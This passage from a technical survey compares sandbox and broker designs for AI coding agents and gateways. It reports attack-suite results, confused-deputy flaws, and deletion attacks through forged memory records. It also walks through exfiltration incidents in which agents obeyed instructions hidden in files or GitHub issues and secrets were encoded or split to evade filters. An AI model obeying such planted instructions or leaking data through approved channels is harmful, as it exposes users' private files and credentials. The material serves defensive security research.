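| Kind of attack | Direct access | Allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | ZTAC's broker, agent not confined | Full ZTAC |
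|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or changing files | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving files for other tools to run | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Using the network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Forging or repeating requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misusing approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Going around the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | **74** | **66** | **56** | **12** | **2** |

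Every attack succeeded with direct access, where nothing blocked it. Full ZTAC blocked 58 attacks and held 14 for review.

All ten attempts to bypass the broker succeeded when the agent was not confined. The agent could read the private key, edit the list of approvals, shorten the log and open its own network connections. An agent that can do these things itself has not really delegated them, however carefully the broker checks requests. Confining the agent stopped all ten attacks without any change to the broker.

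The command sandbox stopped none of the eight attacks that left files for other tools, because the harmful step came later, when the developer used the project outside the sandbox. When the agent tried to write the files, ZTAC blocked three of these attacks and held the other five for review.

The command sandbox's total somewhat exaggerates its disadvantage. Eleven of its 56 failures were against attacks on signed requests and approvals, which it doesn't have. It failed against 45 of the remaining 63 attacks, and ZTAC failed against 2.

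It was also an imitation of deployed sandboxes. Claude Code's protection of settings files, for example, might have stopped attacks that the imitation missed.

Commey based ten of the 74 attacks on publicly disclosed incidents, copying the method of each but not using the affected products. The allowlist stopped none of the ten, and the command sandbox stopped four. ZTAC blocked seven and held the other three for review.

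#### The two attacks that succeeded

Both successful attacks sent an access key to a server that the policy allowed. One encoded the key, and the other split it between two requests, so the broker's search for known key formats missed it. In both cases, the broker sent the requests exactly as it had checked them and to the correct server.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports the same problem in tests with a live model. A sandbox without network access prevented harm in all 14 attack runs, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs because the other two required an upload. When a process outside the sandbox sent approved requests for the agent, all 8 ordinary runs succeeded, but secrets reached the permitted server in 2 attack runs. A search for complete lines from sensitive files stopped those two leaks. In a larger set of tasks, the agent twice got past this search by sending a secret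 value without the rest of its line.

ZTAC could prevent such leaks by never giving the same agent access to both secrets and the network. It can already grant different tools to different agents, but agents that share a broker also share its list of permitted servers.

#### How far the results apply

Commey scripted all the attacks, so the sandbox could be tested separately from whether a model would follow a malicious instruction. Scripting also suits the assumption that the attacker controls the agent completely, but scripts don't adapt when a defence stops them. Joos and Pradel used a live agent and different attacks, so AgentBouncer's results can't be compared with ZTAC's.

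Commey also designed the system, the policy and the attacks, and tested them on only one small project. No existing coding agent has run inside ZTAC. An agent's developers would first have to replace its usual tools with calls to the broker.

The results apply only to macOS, where Apple has deprecated the command that ZTAC uses to start Seatbelt. Commey has not built a Linux version. Existing Linux features could confine the agent, but the sandbox for programs would be harder to build because Landlock, the feature Commey considered, can give a program access to a folder but can't exclude particular files inside it.

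### How much of the result comes from policy

Commey repeated the 74 attacks with individual protections removed. The table also includes confinement of the agent, based on the main results.

| Protection removed | Additional attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Human approval | 18 |
| Confinement of the agent | 10 |
| Path rules in the sandbox for programs | 7 |
| Resolving the object before deciding | 5 |
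| Signatures and checks of the agent's identity | 3 |
| Strict checks on servers, ports and redirects | 3 |
| Protection against repeated requests | 2 |
| Tying approvals to the resolved object | 2 |
| Searching whole web requests for secrets | 2 |

Human approval made the largest difference. Without it, 20 attacks succeeded instead of 2, even though the broker still performed every operation and the agent still had no direct access. The 18 additional successes were 13 of the 14 attacks that ZTAC had held for review and 5 that tried to misuse an approval.

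The figures can't be added together, because some attacks needed more than one protection to stop them. All five attacks that succeeded without resolution also succeeded without approvals. In the `config.txt` example, the broker uses resolution to find that the agent wants `.env`, and a policy rule requires a person to approve that. The broker wouldn't request approval if it applied the rules to the name `config.txt`, or if it had no such rule for `.env`.

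ZTAC is a delegating sandbox because it confines the agent, and the contribution of that confinement is clear. Its policy determines which files are sensitive and when to ask a person, and a filtering sandbox could use many of the same rules. Commey did not test a filter with ZTAC's rules and approvals, so the experiment doesn't show how many attacks delegation would stop if both designs used the same policy. A filter would still have to prevent the races that ZTAC's broker avoids when it opens files.

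Removing the sandbox for programs entirely let only two more attacks through, fewer than removing just its path rules did. ZTAC does not run Python at all without the sandbox, which blocks many attacks but also a lot of ordinary work.

#### The person who approves requests

The result also depends on the reviewer. Nobody answered the 14 held requests, so none of them ran. If a reviewer had approved them all, 13 of those attacks would probably have succeeded, bringing the number of successful attacks to 15.

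Developers often approve an agent's actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't.

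*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review had contributed to 105 of the 290 problem reports it examined. In 80 reports, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on files. ZTAC helps with uninformative prompts, since the reviewer sees "read .env" even if the agent asked for `config.txt`. But it can't make a tired reviewer pay attention, and it also displays the agent's own explanation, which may be misleading. Commey did not study how accurately people judged the requests.

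### Eight flaws in ZTAC itself

While building the attacks and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC that the existing tests had missed. Seven were gaps between a name and an object, the kind of mistake that ZTAC is meant to prevent:

- An approval remained valid after the link in the request had changed to point to another file.
- An approval for a commit remained valid after the agent had staged different changes.
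- The broker checked a file and then opened it by its path, so a folder along the path could change in between.
- A program could write a file in an unprotected folder and then give the folder a protected name.
- The rules distinguished between capital and small letters in the names of new files, but other tools on the same Mac did not.
- The broker copied a file name into the sandbox's rules without marking it as plain text, so a specially chosen name could change the rules.
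- A program could read a protected file through a hard link, although the broker would have required approval for a direct request.

The eighth flaw was an ordinary bug that broke `git diff`. Commey fixed all eight, along with three other security gaps of different kinds.

None of these flaws was a memory error, and Rust, which ZTAC is written in, would not have prevented them. They also did not require a large amount of code. ZTAC's own trusted code has 3,164 lines, slightly fewer than Ostia's 3,400, although this excludes the libraries ZTAC uses for tasks such as signatures and web requests.

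After fixing the seven security flaws, Commey added attacks based on them to the test suite, which affects how to read the final score. ZTAC's success against those attacks shows that the repairs work, but it is weak evidence that no undiscovered flaws remain. Commey acknowledges that extending the suite kept revealing new ways to give an object another name.

The rules for files that other tools run are incomplete for a similar reason. They cover editor tasks, agent settings, Git repositories and Python environments, but not other kinds of file that a tool might run. Such rules also can't deal with ordinary build instructions or tests, which an agent often has to edit and a developer will later run, so someone has to review those changes.

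### The cost in lost work and time

ZTAC completed 43 of 46 individual operations and 4 of 7 longer workflows. Direct access, the allowlist and the command sandbox completed all of them. ZTAC held requests 8 times in the 46 operations. A simulated reviewer approved every request it held.

The three failed operations were starting a program from another program, creating a Python virtual environment (a separate set of packages for one project) and reading `.env` from a Python script. The failed workflows were:

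- creating a virtual environment
- a build that had to start other programs
- an edit followed by `git commit -a`, which commits the current version of every changed file that Git already tracks

ZTAC refuses `git commit -a` because the files could change after the reviewer has approved the commit. The agent can instead stage the files first and then request a normal commit. Build tools routinely start other programs, and ZTAC has no similar workaround for that. To allow it safely, ZTAC would need to ensure that every program started by a request ends when the request does. Commey notes that Linux has a way to do this, but that the usual method, process groups, doesn't guarantee it because a program can leave its group.

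A request that does nothing takes 4.0 milliseconds. Authentication takes about 3.6 milliseconds of this, mainly because the broker saves each request's identifier to disk so that nobody can repeat the request after a restart. A deployment that gave up this protection could be faster. Resolving the request and making the decision take only 0.012 milliseconds in this simple case.

Starting a program takes longer under ZTAC. A short Python program took 26.4 milliseconds with it and 8.0 without it, probably because Python checks many files when it starts. Once a program is running, it reads and writes project files without going through the broker.

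The broker handles only one request at a time, so it could complete about 200 small file reads per second for one client and about 300 in total for up to 16 clients. A long-running program also makes every other agent sharing the broker wait. J2's single monitor had a similar problem, which Ostia avoided by giving each process its own broker. ZTAC's design likewise calls for a separate broker for each agent session.

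Using the same path rules for the agent and its programs also prevents some useful policies. Roy wanted a compiler to read scientific code that the agent was not allowed to see. ZTAC can't allow this, because a program never gets more access to protected files than the agent has without approval. Roy describes a separate broker that could come close. It would keep the protected files under another user account, build a version of the code that the agent names, and return only selected output. But compiler errors can quote lines from the protected files, and if the broker removes those lines, the agent may be unable to find and correct its mistakes.

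## When the broker's own authority is misused

A broker can receive every request, check it and act on the right object, and still do something its operator never meant to permit. Unlike the flaws in Chrome's browser process, this doesn't require a bug in the broker's code. A confused deputy is a trusted component that someone induces to use its own authority for a purpose other than the one it was given for. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 note *The Confused Deputy*.

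### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy's story dates from about 1974 and is only "nearly true", according to Agent Communications Vault's *The Confused Deputy (or why capabilities might have been invented)*. The company Tymshare kept a Fortran compiler in a system directory named SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics in a file there, so Tymshare licensed it to write to any file in SYSX, including the system's billing file, BILL. Users could also have the compiler write debugging output to a file they named.

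1. A user runs the compiler and names BILL as the output file.
2. The compiler asks the operating system to open BILL for writing.
3. The operating system checks whether the compiler may write to BILL, and the licence says yes.
4. The compiler writes its debugging output over the billing records.

The user had no right to write to BILL. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* explain that the compiler has authority from two sources, the user and the system. The check in step 3 can't take into account which source the compiler should be using.

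Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could reject output files outside the user's own directory, but people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject names in SYSX, but that directory did not exist when programmers wrote the code, and some users may have legitimate access to it. It could reject BILL, but SYSX holds other sensitive files too. The code was correct until Tymshare added the licence, so nobody could have found the mistake by reviewing the compiler alone.

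The same thing can happen to an agent gateway. A tool that summarises any file an agent names may be harmless until an administrator gives the gateway access to the payroll folder for some other tool. The agent may then be able to get summaries of payroll files.

### Whose rights the final check covers

Under filtering, the document viewer opens files with its own rights, so if the monitor wrongly approves a file that Ana isn't allowed to read, the kernel still blocks access. Under delegation, the broker uses its own rights to open the file the client names, which puts it in the same position as the compiler.

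Hardy's subtitle suggests capabilities as the remedy. A capability is a reference that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it, much like an open descriptor. With capabilities, the user's command shell would open the output file with the user's rights and pass the descriptor to the compiler. If the user couldn't open BILL, the shell would have no descriptor to pass. The compiler would write its statistics through a separate descriptor and wouldn't need a list of forbidden names.

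Ostia mostly passes descriptors in the other direction, from broker to client, and its clients still request files by name. For protection, the broker opens each file under the client's recorded user identity.

A gateway often can't do this, because it uses one service account for all users. Suppose Ana's agent requests a support ticket from a department whose records she isn't allowed to see. The ticket system checks the gateway's account, which can read every ticket, and returns the ticket. To prevent this, the gateway has to identify Ana as the user behind the request and reproduce the ticket system's access rules. If the gateway instead uses a separate token for each user, the ticket system can apply those rules itself.

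| Broker | Whose rights the final check covers | What a gap in the broker's own rules can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Hardy's compiler | The compiler's | Any file in SYSX |
| Ostia | The client's user's | Files that the user could open anyway |
| Gateway with one service account | The gateway's | Everything the account can reach |
| Gateway with a token for each user | The user's | Everything the user can reach |

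Even the last arrangement gives too much authority to an agent that reads email. The token correctly identifies Ana, but the request may have originated with someone who emailed her. The token must therefore grant fewer rights than the user has. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the machine a token with reduced rights for one session. That token can expire or be revoked without affecting the user's login. Anthropic leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user, and suspects the answer is a mixture.

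### Frameworks that check the tool but not the values

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that passes the model's tool calls to ordinary code. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the source code of three frameworks: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. Mellafe Zuvic looked for anything that checks the specific values in a tool call before the tool runs and refuses the call if the check fails.

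By default, LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and pass it the model's arguments. At most, they check that the arguments have the right form, so an attacker's account number would pass. Stripe's toolkit limits which actions an agent can take, and the payment key can have restricted rights, but the toolkit still forwards the model's choice of customer and amount. Mellafe Zuvic calls such limits "capability gating", although a list of available tools is not a capability in Hardy's sense.

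The finding applies to the default setup. Developers can add their own checks or ask a person for approval. Stripe's remote servers, which the audit did not cover, may have further protections.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic built LangChain tools for an imaginary shop and gave the framework a tool call that changed the shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran it. The same call failed when it had to pass through ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic wrote for the study. ScopeGate permits a call only if all of these hold:

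- The operator's policy lists the tool.
- Every restricted argument, such as the payout account, has a value on the operator's list.
- A payment amount is an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
- Where the policy demands it, the call comes with a key, supplied from outside the model, that limits repeated requests.

An error during the check also counts as a refusal. The decision does not use a language model, and no part of the policy may come from a model's output, because the text that corrupted the call could then corrupt the policy too.

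| Test of ScopeGate | Unauthorised calls | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared attempts to get past the rules | 48 | 0 |
| A model that adapts to each refusal, over 40 rounds | 29 | 0 |
| Payout changes attempted by three models, 10 trials each | 30 | 0 |

ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a control test. An early prototype mistakenly accepted the special value "not a number" as an amount, because it checked only whether the amount exceeded the ceiling, and that comparison is always false for "not a number".

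These zeros are weak evidence, since a list of approved accounts will reject an unlisted account almost by definition. They show that the checker has few coding errors of the kinds Mellafe Zuvic tested. A call can still be wrong even if its values are approved. The ten legitimate calls also give little evidence of how often the checker would block calls it should allow. A shop seldom changes its payout account, so its list is easy to maintain, but a support agent may have to refund customers whom nobody could have listed beforehand.

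The gap matters more for some models. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that the 12 low-cost models attempted the unauthorised action in an average of 60.3% of trials, compared with 18.9% for the 15 leading models. Companies may well choose the cheaper models for routine, high-volume work. These were attempts in a simulated setting, so the figures don't estimate how often real attacks succeed.

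### What scoped tokens changed

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, studied agents that could delete files. The agent's stored memory contained an instruction to preserve a project and a forged record with a claim of special authority and an order to delete the files. The system prompt did not prohibit deletion. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro each called the deletion tool in all 150 of their trials. Without the false claim of authority, they did so in 0%, 36% and 62% of trials, respectively.

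That was one wording, and a very effective one. Leong then tried 50 different prompts on 29 models, in 14,294 trials with simulated deletion. The average failure rate depended on what counted as a failure:

| Calls counted as failures | Average rate |
|---|---|
| Deleting the protected directory or something in it | 1.21% |
| The same, or deleting a directory above it | 12.9% |
| Any deletion | 20.2% |

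The narrowest rule, which Leong fixed in advance, missed most of the calls that would have destroyed the project. It looked for a path in the text of the call, a mistake filters have made since J2, so it missed calls that would have deleted a parent directory and everything inside it. Leong chose the middle rule after looking at the data, which is normally a reason for suspicion, but the narrowest rule's flaw supports the choice.

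The rates fell under a stricter system prompt. Fifteen models given read-only instructions called the tool in 1.76% of 7,500 trials, but these trials also used a new set of prompts, so the stricter instructions may not explain the whole drop. Defences written into the prompt worked for some models and failed for others, and an attacker who adapted could defeat them on the vulnerable models.

Leong therefore also tested a monitor outside the model. It accepts only signed records into the agent's context, and a token limits where the agent can delete files. In 750 of the 1,350 sandbox trials, a record was forged, altered, replayed or unsigned, and the monitor rejected all 750 before any model read them. In the remaining trials, there were 83 attempts to delete something outside a token's scope, but no file outside the scope was deleted. Of those attempts, 34 used symbolic links that a check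 on the path's text would have allowed.

The token offered no protection inside its scope. In 31 of 42 trials, a deputy with a valid token still caused deletions there. A valid token allows any deletion within its scope, whether or not anyone wanted it. That may be good enough for a folder of temporary files, but it is much less reassuring if the scope is a year of Ana's reports.

Leong describes the sandbox trials as a test that the checks work as designed, and makes no claim about how well they would withstand a determined attacker. In the October 2026 version, Leong also corrects the main results of an earlier version and withdraws the statement that the code and data were public, so other researchers can't yet repeat the work from the original materials.

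### Data that left through an approved domain

Scoped tokens and lists of approved values usually restrict each call separately. An agent may have good reason to read a confidential report and to send a message to a supplier, but if it does both, the report can end up with the supplier. Both attacks that got past ZTAC exploited a permitted server in this way.

Anthropic describes a case that an outside researcher reported in Claude Cowork, which runs code in a virtual machine. The machine's network traffic goes through a proxy with a list of approved domains. The list had to include Anthropic's `api.anthropic.com` because Cowork doesn't work without it.

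1. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an API key that belonged to the attacker.
2. Claude followed the instructions and read other files in the folder.
3. Claude used the attacker's key to send those files to Anthropic's file storage service.
4. The proxy checked the destination, found an approved domain and passed the request on.
5. The service stored the files in the attacker's account.

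The user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine the whole time, as the design required. The attack didn't need them, because a document can carry a credential in as easily as it carries instructions. Keeping credentials away from an agent is therefore only half of the condition, and the gateway must also refuse any that the agent brings along. (CapSeal's executor does this when it rejects an agent's own authorisation header.)

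Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that intercepts traffic to the company's API and accepts only requests with the session token issued to that virtual machine. It also blocks headers that would make the server fetch material from elsewhere. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork requests from those of other customers.

Anthropic's engineers now recommend treating each entry on the list as a grant of every function the domain offers, though they had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. If a company approved a code-hosting site so that an agent could download libraries, the agent could also upload files, post comments and create public projects there. A narrower rule would name the operation and the account as well as the domain, which is roughly what an executor does when it builds the request itself.

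Such leaks are also hard to find afterwards. As Anthropic points out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

### GitLost

On 7 July 2026, Noma Security disclosed a similar problem, which it named GitLost, in GitHub Agentic Workflows. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), an outsider could obtain data from private repositories by posting a single issue, such as a bug report, in a public one. The workflow Noma tested read public issues, had access to private repositories and could post comments. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that the agent followed instructions hidden in the issue and posted the private data in a public comment.

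The agent needed all three permissions for the leak, and each is ordinary on its own. GitHub's staged writes don't prevent it, because the workflow was allowed to post comments. GitHub's default settings would have prevented it. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* explains that an agent can read the current repository and public ones, and that its owner has to configure an additional credential before it can read other private repositories. Like the licence on Hardy's compiler, that credential serves a sensible purpose, but adding it can let a previously safe workflow leak private code.

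#### Filtering what the agent reads

GitHub published a partial defence before Noma's disclosure. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that decides which material reaches an agent. It ranks material by its author and whether the repository's maintainers have endorsed it, without examining the wording.

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
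| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch |
| Approved | Material from owners, members and collaborators; everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Material from contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Material from anonymous users and new users with no history |
| Blocked | Material from users whom the maintainers have blocked |

The workflow's author sets a minimum level. If the minimum is "approved", a stranger's issue never reaches the agent, so an attack like GitLost fails at the start. But many workflows exist to sort issues from strangers, and these need a lower minimum. A maintainer can raise a single issue to "approved" with a label or an emoji reaction. If the issue's author can edit the text afterwards, the endorsement should cover only the version the maintainer read, for the same reason that ZTAC ties an approval to one object.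 GitHub Next's description doesn't discuss edits.

Integrity filtering belongs to a more general method that also tracks secrecy. Each item and each agent carries a set of secrecy tags, *S*, and a set of integrity tags, *I*. For an agent, *I* is the minimum it requires. The agent may read an item only if

*S*(item) ⊆ *S*(agent) and *I*(item) ⊇ *I*(agent),

and may write to a destination only if

*S*(destination) ⊇ *S*(agent) and *I*(destination) ⊆ *I*(agent).

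Suppose an agent may read the private `payroll` repository, so *S*(agent) = {payroll}. A public issue has no secrecy tags, so it lacks the `payroll` tag and the agent may not comment on it. This rule would have stopped GitLost even if the agent had read and obeyed the malicious issue.

GitHub had not yet enforced the secrecy half of the method. GitHub Next states that the system tracks secrecy but doesn't control it, and that integrity filtering therefore can't prevent leaks between repositories. Enforcement would block harmless comments too, because the rule depends on what the agent is allowed to read, regardless of what its comment contains. An agent with access to `payroll` couldn't thank a stranger for a bug report.

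Until then, a workflow's author can remove much of the danger with a simpler GitHub setting that restricts the agent to the current repository. An agent that answers the public has little to leak if it can't read any private repository.

### One store for all the credentials

An attacker who can take a broker's credentials doesn't need to trick the broker into misusing them. A gateway that holds a whole company's keys is therefore an attractive target, and LiteLLM's record in 2026 is the best-documented example. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that many teams run to reach models from several providers, and it also offers a gateway for MCP tools.

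In March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), where developers get Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they were available for about 40 minutes. Teams that ran the official gateway image were safe because the image pinned its components to specific versions.

The April flaw was in the gateway's own key check. LiteLLM looks up the key from each request in a database. Dholakia and Jaffer explain in *Security Update* that a crafted key could interfere with the database query, so an attacker without a valid key might reach the data. In *CVE-2026-42208*, Clark (2026) reported targeted attempts to exploit the flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure. The attackers sought the tables that held the gateway's keys and the credentials for model providers, according to ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM*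 (2026).

The October attack began with a different broker. LiteLLM's developers had an experimental platform through which agents could submit pull requests, and the platform held a GitHub token for this. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, sets out what followed:

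1. In May, the platform's master key appeared in a public repository. The developers removed the file and noted that they had to revoke the key, but never did.
2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and took the GitHub token.
3. The attacker used that token to steal others, including those of two engineers.
4. Approval rules blocked an attempt to redirect the release system to malicious code, so the attacker switched the rules off with the owner's token.
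5. On 21 October, the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, but the developers had relaxed this rule earlier that week. Wang acknowledges that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway. A token limited to proposing changes to a few repositories would not have let the attacker remove it, though it might still have let them run some code and steal secrets.

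Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the malicious version collected passwords and keys from any machine that installed it, and also took the provider keys from the gateway's database. This time the official images were affected too. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate of about 49,000 downloads and reports that the attacker was trying out stolen cloud credentials within hours. A download does not necessarily mean a compromise, and no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

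#### Would it be safer to spread the credentials out?

The October attack only partly supports the case against storing credentials centrally. The malware ran whenever Python started and took whatever it found, so keys scattered across developers' machines were exposed too. Central storage added the contents of the gateway's database to the loss. The audit of agent skills cited by Yu and colleagues suggests that spreading credentials among agents also has a poor record.

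Suppose 100 agents each hold a different credential, and each has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year. On average, the company loses two credentials a year. If a gateway holds all 100 instead and has a 1% chance of being broken into in a year, the average loss falls to one, but a break-in would expose all 100 at once. A company that could recover from losing two credentials but not 100 might reasonably leave them with the agents, despite the higher average loss.

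The comparison changes if the agents all hold copies of the same service account's credential, a common arrangement because it is convenient, since any one of them can then leak it. If each of 100 agents has an independent 2% chance of leaking the credential, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The gateway is then clearly the better place to keep it, provided that the gateway's own chance of compromise is anywhere near 1%.

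That proviso is hard to meet for software that many teams install like any other library. SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* quotes the view that a component with this much authority needs the scrutiny given to a secrets manager, a system built to guard keys. A company can also limit the damage from a single theft by running separate gateways for separate departments or by using credentials that expire in minutes. SUDP's locked credentials help if someone steals the broker's database, but an attacker who controls the running broker can still take each credential as it is unlocked.
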